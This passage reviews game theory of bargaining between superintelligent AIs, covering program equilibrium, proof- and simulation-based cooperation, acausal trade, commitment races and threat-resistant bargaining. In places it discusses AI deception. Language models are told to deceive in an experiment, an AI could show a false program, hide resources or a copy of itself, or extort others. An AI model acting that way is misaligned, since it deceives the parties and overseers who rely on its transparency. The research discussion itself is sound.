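Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers to explain the commitment problem. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise not to. Repeated dealings don't help, because the first betrayal kills the victim, who then can't retaliate.

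The two machines would be in this position if the one that attacked first had a 90% chance of winning. A surprise attack would be worth 108 of the attacker's own product, more than any division or merger could guarantee to both. Both machines would prefer the merger's 100 of each to an open war, but each would be tempted to strike before the merger was complete. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages this large have often caused wars by themselves. He thinks first-strike advantages more often shrink the range of workable bargains, which makes other obstacles harder to overcome.

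He takes preventive war more seriously. Suppose two states contest a territory worth 1 unit a year for ten years. If they fight, each loses 1 unit and the winner gets everything from then on. One state is in decline, with a 50% chance of winning a war this year but only a 20% chance from next year. If it attacks now, it expects 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 units. If it waits, its rival can concede at most the whole territory for this year, which is worth 1 unit. After that, the rival only needs to offer what the declining state could expect from a later war, 0.2 × 9 − 1 = 0.8 units. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.8 units, so the declining state attacks, even though neither side has misjudged anything. The rising state would promise better terms to avoid the war, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was strong.

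A machine could solve this problem by changing what it wants. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine an AI that promises to reward a woman named Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, the AI gains nothing by rewarding her, and Alice can foresee this. If she can see the AI rewrite its utility function so that breaking its word would greatly lower its utility, she can believe the promise. A values handshake goes further, because a successor that cares about both parents' goals has no reason to reopen the terms even when one parent would have grown stronger had the two not merged.

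A merger works only if other agents can see at least part of the new utility function. Miller and his co-authors describe an AI that has sincerely changed its goal but still searches its own code for a hidden mechanism that would change it back. Its earlier self might have planted one and then altered its memories. If an AI can't rule this out about itself, a rival examining it from outside has even more reason to doubt that the change will last.

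Indivisible stakes look like the easiest obstacle for machines to overcome. Fearon already considers them the weakest of his three explanations for human wars, because states can pay each other, link one dispute to another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. The rival candidates for the Spanish throne, whose dispute set off the Franco-Prussian War, could have reigned in alternate years, but the conventions of the time made that unthinkable. Machines could draw lots too, but a lottery works only if the loser accepts the result, and Powell (2006) concludes that indivisibility is really a commitment problem.

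### Programs that read each other

Promises would be easier to trust if each side could read the rule the other would follow. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) trace this idea to a 1988 article by Howard. Tennenholtz (2004) developed it formally in a paper also titled *Program equilibrium*. Each player in the prisoner's dilemma submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then cooperates or defects on that player's behalf. This is possible because a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same.

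Tennenholtz's program compares the opponent's text with its own. It cooperates if the two match exactly and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, two players who submit it get $3 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most $1. So neither has a reason to switch, and they cooperate in a one-shot game without a sheriff.

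Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call arrangements like this very brittle in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. If two programmers have the same idea but one of them adds a comment or renames a variable, their programs no longer match, and they get $1 each. Two civilizations that wrote their programs independently would have practically no chance of matching character for character. They would have to agree on the text beforehand, and each could still submit a program that always defects. Two programs that always defect also form an equilibrium, so being able to read each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

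### Cooperation by proof

A sturdier program would respond to what the opponent does, regardless of how its code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by LaVictoire, Mihaly Barasz and four others, describes one such program. It reads the opponent's code and searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it, because it cooperates only with opponents that will cooperate with it.

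When the program plays against a copy of itself, both cooperate because of a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem. This outcome is harder to see because each program cooperates only after proving that the other will, and this circularity might seem to make both searches fail and both programs defect.

Löb's theorem concerns claims of the form "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true". If a system of proof that can do ordinary arithmetic can prove this claim for a particular *S*, it can also prove *S* itself. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove the claim for every *S*, so it cannot establish its own reliability.

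Now let *S* be the statement that both programs cooperate. If *S* had a proof, each program's search would find it, both programs would cooperate, and *S* would be true. This reasoning depends only on the programs' code, so the proof system can reproduce it and prove that if *S* has a proof, *S* is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove *S* itself. Both searches find that proof, so both programs cooperate.

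The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let *L* be the sentence "if *L* has a proof, then *S* is true", and suppose that *L* has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that *L* has one. Combining this with *L* gives a proof of *S*, and by assumption, a proof of *S* makes *S* true. So if *L* has a proof, *S* is true. That is what *L* states, so this argument is a proof of *L*, and *S* follows.

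A real program can't search forever, so it needs a limit on the length of the proofs it considers. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier result by Critch and others that two copies still cooperate if the limit is large enough. The paper also restates the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. But some of the paper's other results depend on unsettled questions about how long certain proofs must be.

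Proof is a demanding standard for real minds because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Another weakness is that if the opponent always cooperates, the program finds the proof and cooperates, earning $3 when it could have earned $5 by defecting. An interview with Oesterheld, AXRP's *49* (2026), discusses ways of avoiding this.

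### Cooperation by simulation

A program that can't prove what its opponent will do might run the opponent's code instead. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) avoids this with a program that cooperates with a small probability *e*. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the result.

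When two such programs meet, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. Eventually one of the simulated programs draws the rare outcome and cooperates without running another simulation. The program simulating it copies that move, as does each program before it, all the way back to the start. Both real programs therefore always cooperate, however small *e* is.

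The chain ends sooner if *e* is larger. Let *N* be the average number of program runs in it. The first run always happens, and with probability 1 − *e* it starts another chain just like the first, so *N* = 1 + (1 − *e*)*N*. This gives *N* = 1/*e*, or 100 runs when *e* is 0.01. A small *e* can therefore cause long run times, and *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a critical post on LessWrong, includes this in the weaknesses it lists.

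A larger *e* also makes the program easier to exploit. Against an opponent that always defects, the program cooperates with probability *e*, so the opponent earns 5*e* + (1 − *e*) = 1 + 4*e* dollars on average. With *e* at 0.01, that is $1.04, far below the $3 it would earn by cooperating. An opponent could instead defect with some small probability *d*. It gains $2 each time it defects while the program cooperates, or about 2*d* on average. But the program copies a simulated defection with probability (1 − *e*)*d*, and each time the opponent loses $3. Occasional defection therefore doesn't increase the opponent's average earnings as long as 3(1 − *e*) is at least 2, or *e* is at most one third.

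This calculation assumes that the opponent behaves the same way in a simulation as in reality. An opponent that could tell the difference would cooperate in simulations and defect in reality. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, therefore design their version of the program so that no program can learn how deep in the chain of simulations it is.

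The three programs compare as follows.

| Program | Against its exact copy | Against a reworded copy | Against a program that always defects | Against a program that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches text | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Searches for a proof | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Simulates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects, except with probability *e* | Cooperates |

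Civilizations that developed separately might well settle on different methods. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) shows that a program that simulates its opponent and one that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate do cooperate with each other, and that the pair is an equilibrium. The two sides would not have to agree on a method in advance, as long as each could read and run the other's code.

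### Revealing secrets on conditions

These programs deal with broken promises but not with private information, because the prisoner's dilemma has none. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend them to cover it. In their example, one country offers to divide a territory with another, which can accept or go to war. Only the second country knows whether its army is weak or strong. It also has a weak point in one of two places. The first country would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more than that by attacking the wrong one, so it won't attack on a guess.

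A strong country would like to prove its strength to get a better offer, but inspectors measuring its army would also find its weak point, so it keeps them out. If the other country thinks a strong opponent is unlikely enough, it makes a low offer, and the two fight if the opponent turns out to be strong. The option of revealing everything doesn't prevent this war, because using it would leave the strong country worse off.

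DiGiovanni and Clifton let each party reveal its secrets conditionally. Each submits a device that reads the other's device. The second country's device lets the inspectors in only if the first country's device will respond by keeping to the agreed division and not launching a sneak attack. If a party submits any other device, it learns nothing and the others punish it. They prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome that gives every party at least as much as it could expect while the others were punishing it. These include every efficient outcome that meets this condition, so the countries can avoid the war.

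In the first version the devices have to recognize one another exactly, which makes them as brittle as Tennenholtz's program. The second version therefore builds on Oesterheld's simulations. Each program occasionally reveals its secrets unconditionally, and otherwise checks whether the others would reveal theirs and cooperate. With three or more parties, every program has to simulate several others, and the number of simulations can grow without end. To prevent this, the programs share random numbers, so that all simulations at the same depth stop together. The result is only approximately an equilibrium, because a party may still gain by cheating, but the gain is at most (1 − *e*)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2 per cent of that payoff when *e* is 0.01.

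The scheme requires a party to share its source code so that others can check its device, but the code may also reveal the party's secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both AIs in a sealed box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what the devices have agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send out more, the box deletes its contents. They point out that no mediator has to make any decisions, but both parties would still have to trust the box, and they would probably have to build it together. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that neither human institutions nor present AI systems are as transparent as their scheme requires.

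### Experiments with language models

Language models can now read and write code, so researchers have begun to test some of this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first checked whether models could understand a strategy from its code. They took 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked each model whether a given program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. They then ran the programs to find the right answers.

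The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time on code without comments or telling strategy names, and 84 per cent of the time on code with every name scrambled. The models were therefore following the logic and not just recognizing famous strategies by their labels. They did worse on programs that make random choices, as Oesterheld's program does at its first step.

The researchers then had copies of another model, Kimi-K2, play against each other. In each of ten stages, each player wrote a Python program that could read the opponent's program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. Before writing its next program, each player could study the code its opponent had just used. One game was the prisoner's dilemma. In the other, the players moved around a grid collecting coloured coins, and when a player took a coin of the opponent's colour, it gained 1 point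 and the opponent lost 2. The researchers told some players simply to maximize their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive wherever it helped. They repeated each pairing ten times.

The players told to deceive tried hardest to exploit their opponents and were the only ones to write feints into their code, but they did not score substantially more than their opponents in either game. The players told to avoid deception wrote many countermeasures and often imitated the other side's code. It is encouraging that open code gave liars so little advantage. But the same model played both sides, and players could replace their programs after ten rounds, whereas two powers considering a merger would need to bind themselves permanently.

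Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also mention an earlier experiment in which agents trained by trial and error could inspect each other's workings and still failed to settle on cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) addresses the practical difficulties of program equilibrium by proposing language models as approximate interpreters of each other's programs. This would avoid the need for a proof or an exact simulation, but a model might misjudge a program written to mislead it.

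### Reading minds and finding what they hide

In all these games, the program a player submits is the one that acts. Tennenholtz ensures this by having a shared computer run both programs, but two rival civilizations don't have one. The thumbtack machine could show its rival a cooperative program and run a different one, which DiGiovanni and Clifton list among the obstacles to using their scheme.

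Dai's jointly built successor avoids part of the problem, because the parents can watch each other build it and don't have to inspect each other's minds. The successor in effect serves as the shared computer. One LessWrong contributor argued that joint construction would make enforcement easy for AIs and that the hard part would be agreeing on the terms.

When Dai returned to the subject on LessWrong, a reader objected that an advanced AI might have no explicit utility function to contribute, only goals encoded in a neural network in a form that is hard to write down. Dai replied that the AIs could merge without writing their goals down, by isolating the parts of their networks that encode them and building a successor that maximizes a weighted average of those parts' outputs. They would probably still need to look inside those parts to bargain over the weights. If some AIs' goals were too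 entangled to isolate, he saw no clear reason why AIs with separable goals couldn't be nearly as intelligent, and he expected those AIs to outcompete the others because they could merge.

Dai's reply is a forecast about competition among many designs, so it doesn't help two powers that already exist and whose goals aren't separable. He also offers no evidence that an AI could have separable goals without losing much of its intelligence. DiGiovanni and Clifton are more cautious. They doubt that independently trained AIs could understand the commitments in each other's networks unless their developers had coordinated beforehand, which developers in different galaxies would not have done.

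Even a partial understanding of the other party may support cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues model programs that have only a rough idea of their opponent, gained for example by asking it questions or knowing which family of AIs it belongs to. In their simulated prisoner's dilemmas, the more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation they could sustain in equilibrium, and the more cooperation emerged in a population where successful programs spread.

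Even if the successor were perfectly transparent, each parent could still doubt that the other had handed over everything. Suppose the thumbtack machine secretly keeps 10 units of iron and makes 10 extra thumbtacks from them, while the successor makes 20 fewer paperclips. The totals are then 80 paperclips and 110 thumbtacks instead of 100 of each. A hidden weapon would be worse, and so would a hidden copy of the parent that still had the old goal and waited for a chance to seize the successor's resources. An audit can confirm what a machine has handed over, but to confirm that it kept nothing, the auditor would have to search everywhere the machine has ever been able to reach.

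The handover is also dangerous, because a machine that gives up its resources first is briefly vulnerable to the other. Fearon notes that when territory is a source of military strength, peaceful concessions fail only if the smallest possible transfer causes a jump in one side's chances of winning. If two machines gave their metal to the successor in small amounts and at the same rate, neither might ever have a chance to take advantage of the other.

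How much risk of betrayal a machine should accept in a merger depends on its alternative. Suppose betrayal has probability *h* and would leave the victim with nothing. A machine that expects 100 of its product from an honest merger then expects 100(1 − *h*) overall. If the alternative is war, the thumbtack machine should merge if *h* is below 52 per cent, and the paperclip machine if it is below 28 per cent. But if they could instead divide the metal and trade, losing a tenth of their output in the process, the paperclip machine would make 99 paperclips and keep its own defences. It should then refuse to merge if it thinks the chance of betrayal is above 1 per cent.

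## Bargaining with agents one can predict but never meet

Two civilizations in different universes can't inspect each other or exchange resources, but they might still bargain through acausal trade, in which each predicts what the other wants and would do in return, then acts on that prediction. According to the AI Alignment Forum's entry *Acausal trade*, neither may have direct evidence that the other exists.

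*The Hour I First Believed* explains the mechanism with a prisoner's dilemma between two people in separate rooms. They can't talk, but each has a supercomputer with a perfect simulation of the other's brain, and each knows the other has one too. Suppose you run your simulation and find that the other player plans to defect. You decide to defect as well, they foresee it, and you each get $1 instead of the $3 you would each have got by cooperating.

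Alexander suggests that the players negotiate through their models of each other:

1. You think of a deal in which you both cooperate.
2. The other player sees the thought in their model of you.
3. You add that if they accept, they should think that they accept.
4. You check your model of them to see whether they do, and cooperate if so.
5. The other player checks you in the same way and cooperates too.

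No message has left either room. You also don't need to trust the other player, because you can see in the model whether they will go through with the deal or accept it and then defect at the last moment.

Each player has to know what the other wants, how the other decides, and that the other is predicting them. A comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a LessWrong post defending such trades, explains why the prediction has to run both ways. If a stranger will do you a favour whatever you do, you have no reason to do anything in return. So each player must cooperate only if it predicts that the other will. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) can't make this deal, because once it predicted that the other player would cooperate, it would defect and take $5. The other player would foresee this and defect first.

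If the other player cooperates only when they expect you to cooperate, you do better by cooperating as long as they predict your move correctly more than about 71 per cent of the time. This is the same threshold as for an imperfect copy.

### Why two exact simulations never finish

A perfect simulation of the other player has to include their supercomputer, since their move depends on what it shows them. But their supercomputer is simulating you and your supercomputer, which is simulating them. If each of you thinks for one second and also simulates the other from start to finish, the total time *T* must satisfy *T* = 1 + *T*, which no finite number does. Faster computers don't help, because each computation would still have to contain all of the other and something more.

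The simulating programs in the previous section avoided this by stopping at random. Alexander also describes a simpler case, in which each player has copies of both brains and both players run the same negotiation in parallel. The negotiation can finish if it has a time limit and the copies have no supercomputers of their own. But the copies then match the players as they were before seeing any result, so each player needs a further reason to think the other will act on that result.

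Traders of similar power therefore have to reason about each other more abstractly. You can be confident that a shopkeeper will take your money without simulating the shopkeeper's brain. Similarly, a superintelligence might conclude that almost any agent that wants thumbtacks and understands acausal trade would accept a certain deal. But this conclusion would be about a kind of agent, and the agent that actually exists might be an exception, so the traders would still need some trust.

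### The pact of all superintelligences

Alexander extends the idea to whole universes. One superintelligence wants to protect all sentient beings, and another, in a different universe, wants paperclips. The paperclip maximizer spares a small, undeveloped civilization that it would otherwise destroy, and in exchange the protector turns an uninhabited star into paperclips.

He argues that superintelligences would find it more efficient to merge their goals than to work out every such trade. Each would estimate which others exist, determine what they would all agree to if they could negotiate, and replace its own goal with the average goal of everyone in the pact. He claims that every sane superintelligence would join, because joining always serves its selfish interests better than staying out.

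This works well in a simple case. Suppose the paperclip machine controls a universe with 100 units of brass and the thumbtack machine controls one with 100 units of iron. As before, a unit of brass makes one paperclip or two thumbtacks, and a unit of iron makes two paperclips or one thumbtack. Working alone, the first machine makes 100 paperclips and the second makes 100 thumbtacks. If both adopt an equally weighted sum of their goals, the brass becomes 200 thumbtacks and the iron becomes 200 paperclips, so each machine gets twice as much of what it wants.

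The argument for the pact has five premises:

1. Superintelligences control other universes.
2. Each can work out which others exist and what they want.
3. Each can work out the terms that all of them would accept.
4. Each will keep to those terms although nobody can enforce them.
5. Joining is always better for the joiner than staying out.

The case for a large world supports the existence of other civilizations, but not the claim that each ends in a superintelligence with complete control. To learn what the others want, Alexander's superintelligences model the simplest universes, which in his view exist the most. If only ordinary space is infinite, they would instead have to estimate how often life arises and what it builds. A critic in the comments on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* objects that there are far more possible agents than atoms in the visible universe, too many for even a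 superintelligence to model accurately. The pact needs only the agents' average goal, which could be estimated from a sample, as in polling, but the lack of any sample is a harder problem.

The terms are also hard to work out because utility functions have no common unit. The members can't average them until they have all chosen the same exchange rate without talking to one another. Any machine built to follow causal decision theory would break the terms, since no other universe could punish it.

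The claim that joining is always better fails if members also serve outsiders' goals. In the example, if the thumbtack machine made 200 paperclips whether or not the paperclip machine joined, the paperclip machine could stay out, make 100 more and end up with 300. The members therefore have to exclude anyone they predict would stay out. Joining is worthwhile only to the extent that their predictions depend on what the joiner would really do.

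Joining can also leave a strong member much worse off. Suppose the paperclip machine has 1,000 units of brass and the thumbtack machine has only 10 units of iron. On their own, they make 1,000 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks. If they join and give paperclips and thumbtacks equal weight, all the brass becomes thumbtacks and all the iron becomes paperclips, which leaves the paperclip machine with only 20 paperclips. If the weight on paperclips rises above two thirds, both machines make only paperclips, and the thumbtack machine gets no thumbtacks.

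Both machines would benefit from a simple trade. The paperclip machine could use 10 units of brass to make 20 thumbtacks, and the thumbtack machine could use its iron to make 20 paperclips, for totals of 1,010 paperclips and 20 thumbtacks. A merged goal could produce this result only if it gave paperclips a weight of exactly two thirds and the machines happened to break the tie in favor of this outcome.

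Alexander says that the pact could give weak members less weight, but that strong members might choose to give them more, by the same reasoning as in counterfactual mugging. He adds that doing so might also make the terms easier to calculate.

In his series of posts *Acausal trade*, Armstrong (2017) compares such a deal to insurance against non-existence that is offered only after you exist. If you hear about Omega's game before the coin toss, you gain by committing to pay. But nobody can commit before they exist. Suppose Omega tells you that you had an even chance of being born as someone else, with values you find stupid. From birth, you would give something up and gain nothing by serving those values.

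Armstrong allows that the deal might be profitable if you could be a simulation run before the real you existed, if a large network of agents enforced it, or if people with the other values exist in other worlds and you care about what happens there. The last exception covers much of the pact, because Alexander assumes that every coherent universe exists. But Armstrong regards that case as ordinary acausal trade. A strong machine would then help a weak one for what it gets back, and would have no selfish reason to give extra because it had been lucky.

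Armstrong also compares three kinds of trader. The first bargain as if none of them had been born yet, and serve every possible goal in proportion to the chance that someone with that goal exists. The second give weight to a goal only if someone who has it exists. The third take no trade as their disagreement point, so they refuse any pact they don't expect to gain from, even if it would look fair from behind a veil of ignorance. Each refusal leaves less on offer for the others, so more traders may drop out.

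### Finding a partner

Alexander's two players each know that someone is in the other room. Armstrong instead starts from a model with many rooms, each of which may or may not contain an agent, and no agent knows whether the others exist. An agent can act only in its own room, where it may sacrifice some of its own utility to increase someone else's. It never meets the others, and may not know how many rooms there are or what anyone else wants.

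In this framework, a partner returns your favour only if it exists, wants something you can supply, models you, and acts on that model. Any of these conditions can fail. The second fails if the partner wants all its paperclips in one connected heap, because it gains nothing from a heap in another universe. It also fails if the partner only wants at least one paperclip to exist, because that is already the case.

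You also can't tell a distant partner anything about yourself, so it knows only what it can infer about which kinds of civilization are likely to arise. If yours is unusual, hardly anyone will work toward its goals. An unusual civilization also has less reason to cooperate, since its decision barely affects what anyone predicts. Even a partner that models you correctly may do nothing because it follows causal decision theory, it has a different idea of a fair deal, or its designers prohibited such trades.

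If each of the four conditions independently has a one-half chance of holding, all four hold with probability ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16. You lose something for certain by doing the favour and get the benefit one time in 16, so the benefit has to be more than 16 times the loss. With chances of 90 per cent each, about 1.5 times the loss would be enough. If three of the chances are one half and the fourth is one in a thousand, the benefit has to be more than 8,000 times the loss.

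The conditions may not be independent. An agent that models strangers in other universes may nearly always act on what it learns, in which case the chance of a return is about one in eight and the returned favour needs to be worth only eight times what you give up. A single favour may also benefit many partners. If 1,600 possible agents want thumbtacks and each has a one in 16 chance of returning the favour, you can expect about 100 returns. Each return then needs to be worth only a little more than a hundredth of what you give up to make the thumbtacks.

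*Who's afraid of acausal trades* argues that such trades differ from ordinary ones only in that the information is weaker. In its main example, a historian learns of an ancient civilization that cared where apples were placed and would give to charity in return. The historian knows of nothing that destroyed the civilization, and so puts an apple in the right spot, hoping that a descendant will donate $50. Commenters object that this is an ordinary causal trade because the descendant would see the apple. If the two were in different universes, the descendant would have to infer that the historian existed, liked a particular charity and had probably put the apple there.

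Another commenter suspects that for any trading partner you might think of, there are many rivals that want something else. Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, has the same problem, since other possible gods might reward other beliefs. If 100 distant agents would reward you for placing the apple and another 100 would reward you equally for leaving it out, you have no reason to prefer either. The two groups needn't be equal, because evolution may make some goals much more common than others. But a trader needs evidence of which goals are common, and the mere possibility of a partner doesn't provide any.

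Armstrong later pointed out, in *"Fully" acausal trade*, that a copy of you in the next room is subtly different from a copy in the next universe, because you will interact with the copy in the next room after you have both decided. He says that a simple way of breaking acausal trade, which he had proposed earlier, works between universes but not between rooms. A case about two rooms may therefore seem convincing partly because we imagine the players meeting afterwards.

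### Extortion

If others can predict you, they can also extort you. An agent in another universe can't touch your property, but if you care about what happens in its universe, it can threaten to do something there that you would hate. A civilization that wants nobody anywhere to suffer is more vulnerable to such threats than a machine that values only the number of paperclips, because a distant agent can cause suffering but can't reduce the number of paperclips below zero.

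Suppose an extortionist demands a favour by which it would gain 30 and you would lose 30, each measured in your own units. If you refuse, it will do something that makes it lose 10 and you lose 40. Once it has made the threat and will certainly carry it out, you lose less by giving in. But if you give in with probability *y*, the extortionist gains 30*y* − 10(1 − *y*) = 40*y* − 10 on average, which is positive only when *y* is above one quarter. So an extortionist that can predict you well won't threaten you if you would refuse.

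An updateless agent would therefore adopt a policy of refusing threats and stick to it even when someone threatens it anyway. This policy can still lead to losses, because some extortionists may predict badly or may have committed to threatening everyone. If a fraction *x* of extortionists would threaten the agent whatever its policy, and all of them would threaten it if its policy were to give in, the agent loses an average of 40*x* per extortionist by refusing and 30 by giving in. Refusing is better as long as *x* is below three quarters.

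You could also avoid threats from distant agents by not modelling them. They can't send you a demand, so you can learn of it only by modelling them, and they gain nothing by threatening someone who never does. But you also couldn't trade with them, because that requires modelling them too.

A policy of refusing threats while accepting offers requires a way to tell them apart. In Alexander's trade, a paperclip-making superintelligence spares a civilization, and another superintelligence pays it in paperclips. If the paperclip machine would have destroyed the civilization anyway for its metal, it gives up that metal by sparing it, and the payment is for a service. The same payment is a ransom if the machine would have left the civilization alone but threatens it because the other side cares. The two cases differ only in what the machine would have done if the other side had not cared, a situation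 that never occurs.

One natural baseline is what the machine would have done if nobody had been willing to offer it anything, but the machine can tamper with this baseline. It might have rewritten itself long ago to enjoy destroying civilizations, so that it would now destroy them even if offered nothing. You then have to decide whether the baseline is what the machine would do now or what it would have done before the change, and two reasonable agents might disagree.

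### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that disagreements like this could lead to war between agents that are each trying to resist bullying. He describes agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their acts, ignoring how their present options came about, as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they usually give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation is at stake.

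In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and whoever swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel first wins, because the other driver then has to swerve or crash. If both throw out their steering wheels at once, they crash. Kokotajlo points out that between agents who model each other, who commits first depends on what each one has learned rather than on when each one acts. An agent that works out the other's commitment before making its own will give way. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it learns much about any other, when it is also most likely to make a mistake.

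His main example has two AIs that decide early on to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

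The two rules give different results even in the earlier example with 50 units of each metal, where the machines expected 72 paperclips and 48 thumbtacks from a war. The Nash solution is 100 of each product, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is about 105.5 paperclips and 89 thumbtacks. If the paperclip machine has committed to demanding 105.5 paperclips and the thumbtack machine to demanding 100 thumbtacks, there isn't enough metal to meet both demands. They go to war over a difference of 5.5 paperclips and 11 thumbtacks, although both would have done much better under either solution.

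One objection is that advanced AIs would see this coming. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit quickly may make them decide before they are wise enough to see it. He accepts that ruinous threats are fairly rare among humans, but he argues that an AI can bind itself just by changing its code, may be harder to retaliate against, and may care less about its reputation. Another objection is that an AI that rushes into commitments would fall for many other bad arguments and so be harmless. He hopes this is true but doesn't want to rely on it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. He recalls that he once resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself.

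A less rigid commitment would do less damage. Suppose the thumbtack machine regards 100 of each as fair but sometimes accepts the demand for 105.5 paperclips. If it accepts with probability *a*, the paperclip machine expects 105.5*a* + 72(1 − *a*). This stays below 100 as long as *a* is below about 83 per cent, so the thumbtack machine can accept four times in five without making the larger demand profitable. The two would then fight only some of the time.

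### Safe Pareto improvements and threat-resistant bargaining

The parties could make failed negotiations less harmful instead of trying to prevent them. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how they bargain that leaves nobody worse off than under the original arrangement, however the negotiations would have gone. The parties can therefore accept it without agreeing on who would have won or how likely a war was. CLR published a research agenda on such improvements in April 2026.

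Suppose the paperclip and thumbtack machines each send a representative to negotiate, with instructions to bargain exactly as before. If the talks fail, the machines will simulate a war and give the winner everything. If the representatives would have reached a deal, they still reach the same one. If the talks would have ended in war, the winner now makes 150 of its product instead of 120, because a simulated war destroys no metal, and the loser gets nothing in either case.

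Replacing a real war with a simulated one works only if the representatives fear the simulated war as much as a real one. If they take it less seriously, they will demand more and more often fail to agree, and one side may end up with less than it would have had otherwise. Each representative must also be able to check the other's instructions, and the loser must accept the result. The substitution preserves whatever advantage each side had before, so it doesn't make their demands fairer.

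A potential victim of extortion could use a similar method. The thumbtack machine might instruct its representative to treat the destruction of a worthless heap of scrap as seriously as the loss of 40 thumbtacks. An extortionist could then threaten the scrap and expect the same concessions. If the representative refused, the extortionist would destroy the scrap and the thumbtack machine would lose nothing it valued. But the extortionist has to believe that the representative will give in to threats against the scrap as readily as to threats against the thumbtacks, or it will go on threatening the thumbtacks. An extortionist in another universe would have to predict all of this without seeing the instructions.

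Threat-resistant bargaining is meant to remove the reward for making threats. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, explains how several standard bargaining solutions reward threats. These solutions set the payoffs using a hypothetical contest in which each side tries to maximize its own utility minus the other's, so a side does better in the contest if it can hurt the other more than itself.

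Suppose two people can earn $100 by working together and nothing otherwise, so they would split it evenly. One of them then builds a button that would cost its owner $10 and the other person $40 if pressed. Pressing it would leave the owner $30 ahead of the other person. A standard bargaining solution gives the owner half the joint earnings plus half this lead, or 50 + 15 = $65, and leaves $35 for the other person. The owner never presses the button but gains $15 by having it, so everyone has a reason to build one.

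Diffractor then proposed a solution in which buttons that destroy some of the other side's utility, however powerful, don't change the payoffs. In the example, both people would still get $50. This protects them only if they both use the solution, and two civilizations that can't communicate would each have to arrive at it and predict that the other had too. Diffractor also found that some conditional threats could still get around it, and began looking for a replacement.

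The solution can also treat an honest refusal to trade like a threat. One reader gave the example of a baker who has finished a loaf and must either sell it to one customer or throw it away. Since throwing it away would gain him nothing, the solution sets the price at about a cent, which doesn't cover the cost of his ingredients. He would do better to agree on a price with the customer before he starts baking, while he still has other uses for the flour.

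## Cooperation through correlated decisions

Trade by prediction requires each side to model the other in detail, which humans can't do for any distant civilization. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) doesn't require such a model. Oesterheld illustrates it with an agent that cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives where little suffering remains. It can either do 1 more unit of good for its own goal or build a happy society that makes art and does science, which is worth 100 units to distant agents with broader values. Elsewhere, an agent that cares only about art and interesting things has plenty of both, but its world is also full of war, loneliness and suffering animals. It could relieve much of that suffering while giving up little of its own goal. Neither agent will learn that the other exists. But if they think alike, the first agent's decision to help gives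 it reason to expect that the second will help too.

The argument has five premises:

1. The world contains many agents that can never affect one another.
2. Some of them make decisions in much the same way as you do.
3. Some of those have different values from yours, and both they and you care about what happens far away.
4. Each can sometimes do a lot for the others' goals at little cost to its own.
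5. Your choice is evidence about what the agents who decide like you will choose, and you should take that evidence into account.

If all five are true, you should help distant agents achieve their goals when this takes little away from your own, because your helping makes it more likely that others are helping you. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) describes the situation as a collective prisoner's dilemma.

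A critic might object that your choice changes only your expectations, while the distant agents do whatever they were going to do anyway. CLR replies that in a world that runs on fixed laws, flipping a light switch doesn't change what was going to happen either. This won't persuade a follower of causal decision theory (CDT), who will point out that the switch causes the light to come on, whereas your choice causes nothing in a distant galaxy. CLR's reply shows only that "it was going to happen anyway" is not a sufficient objection.

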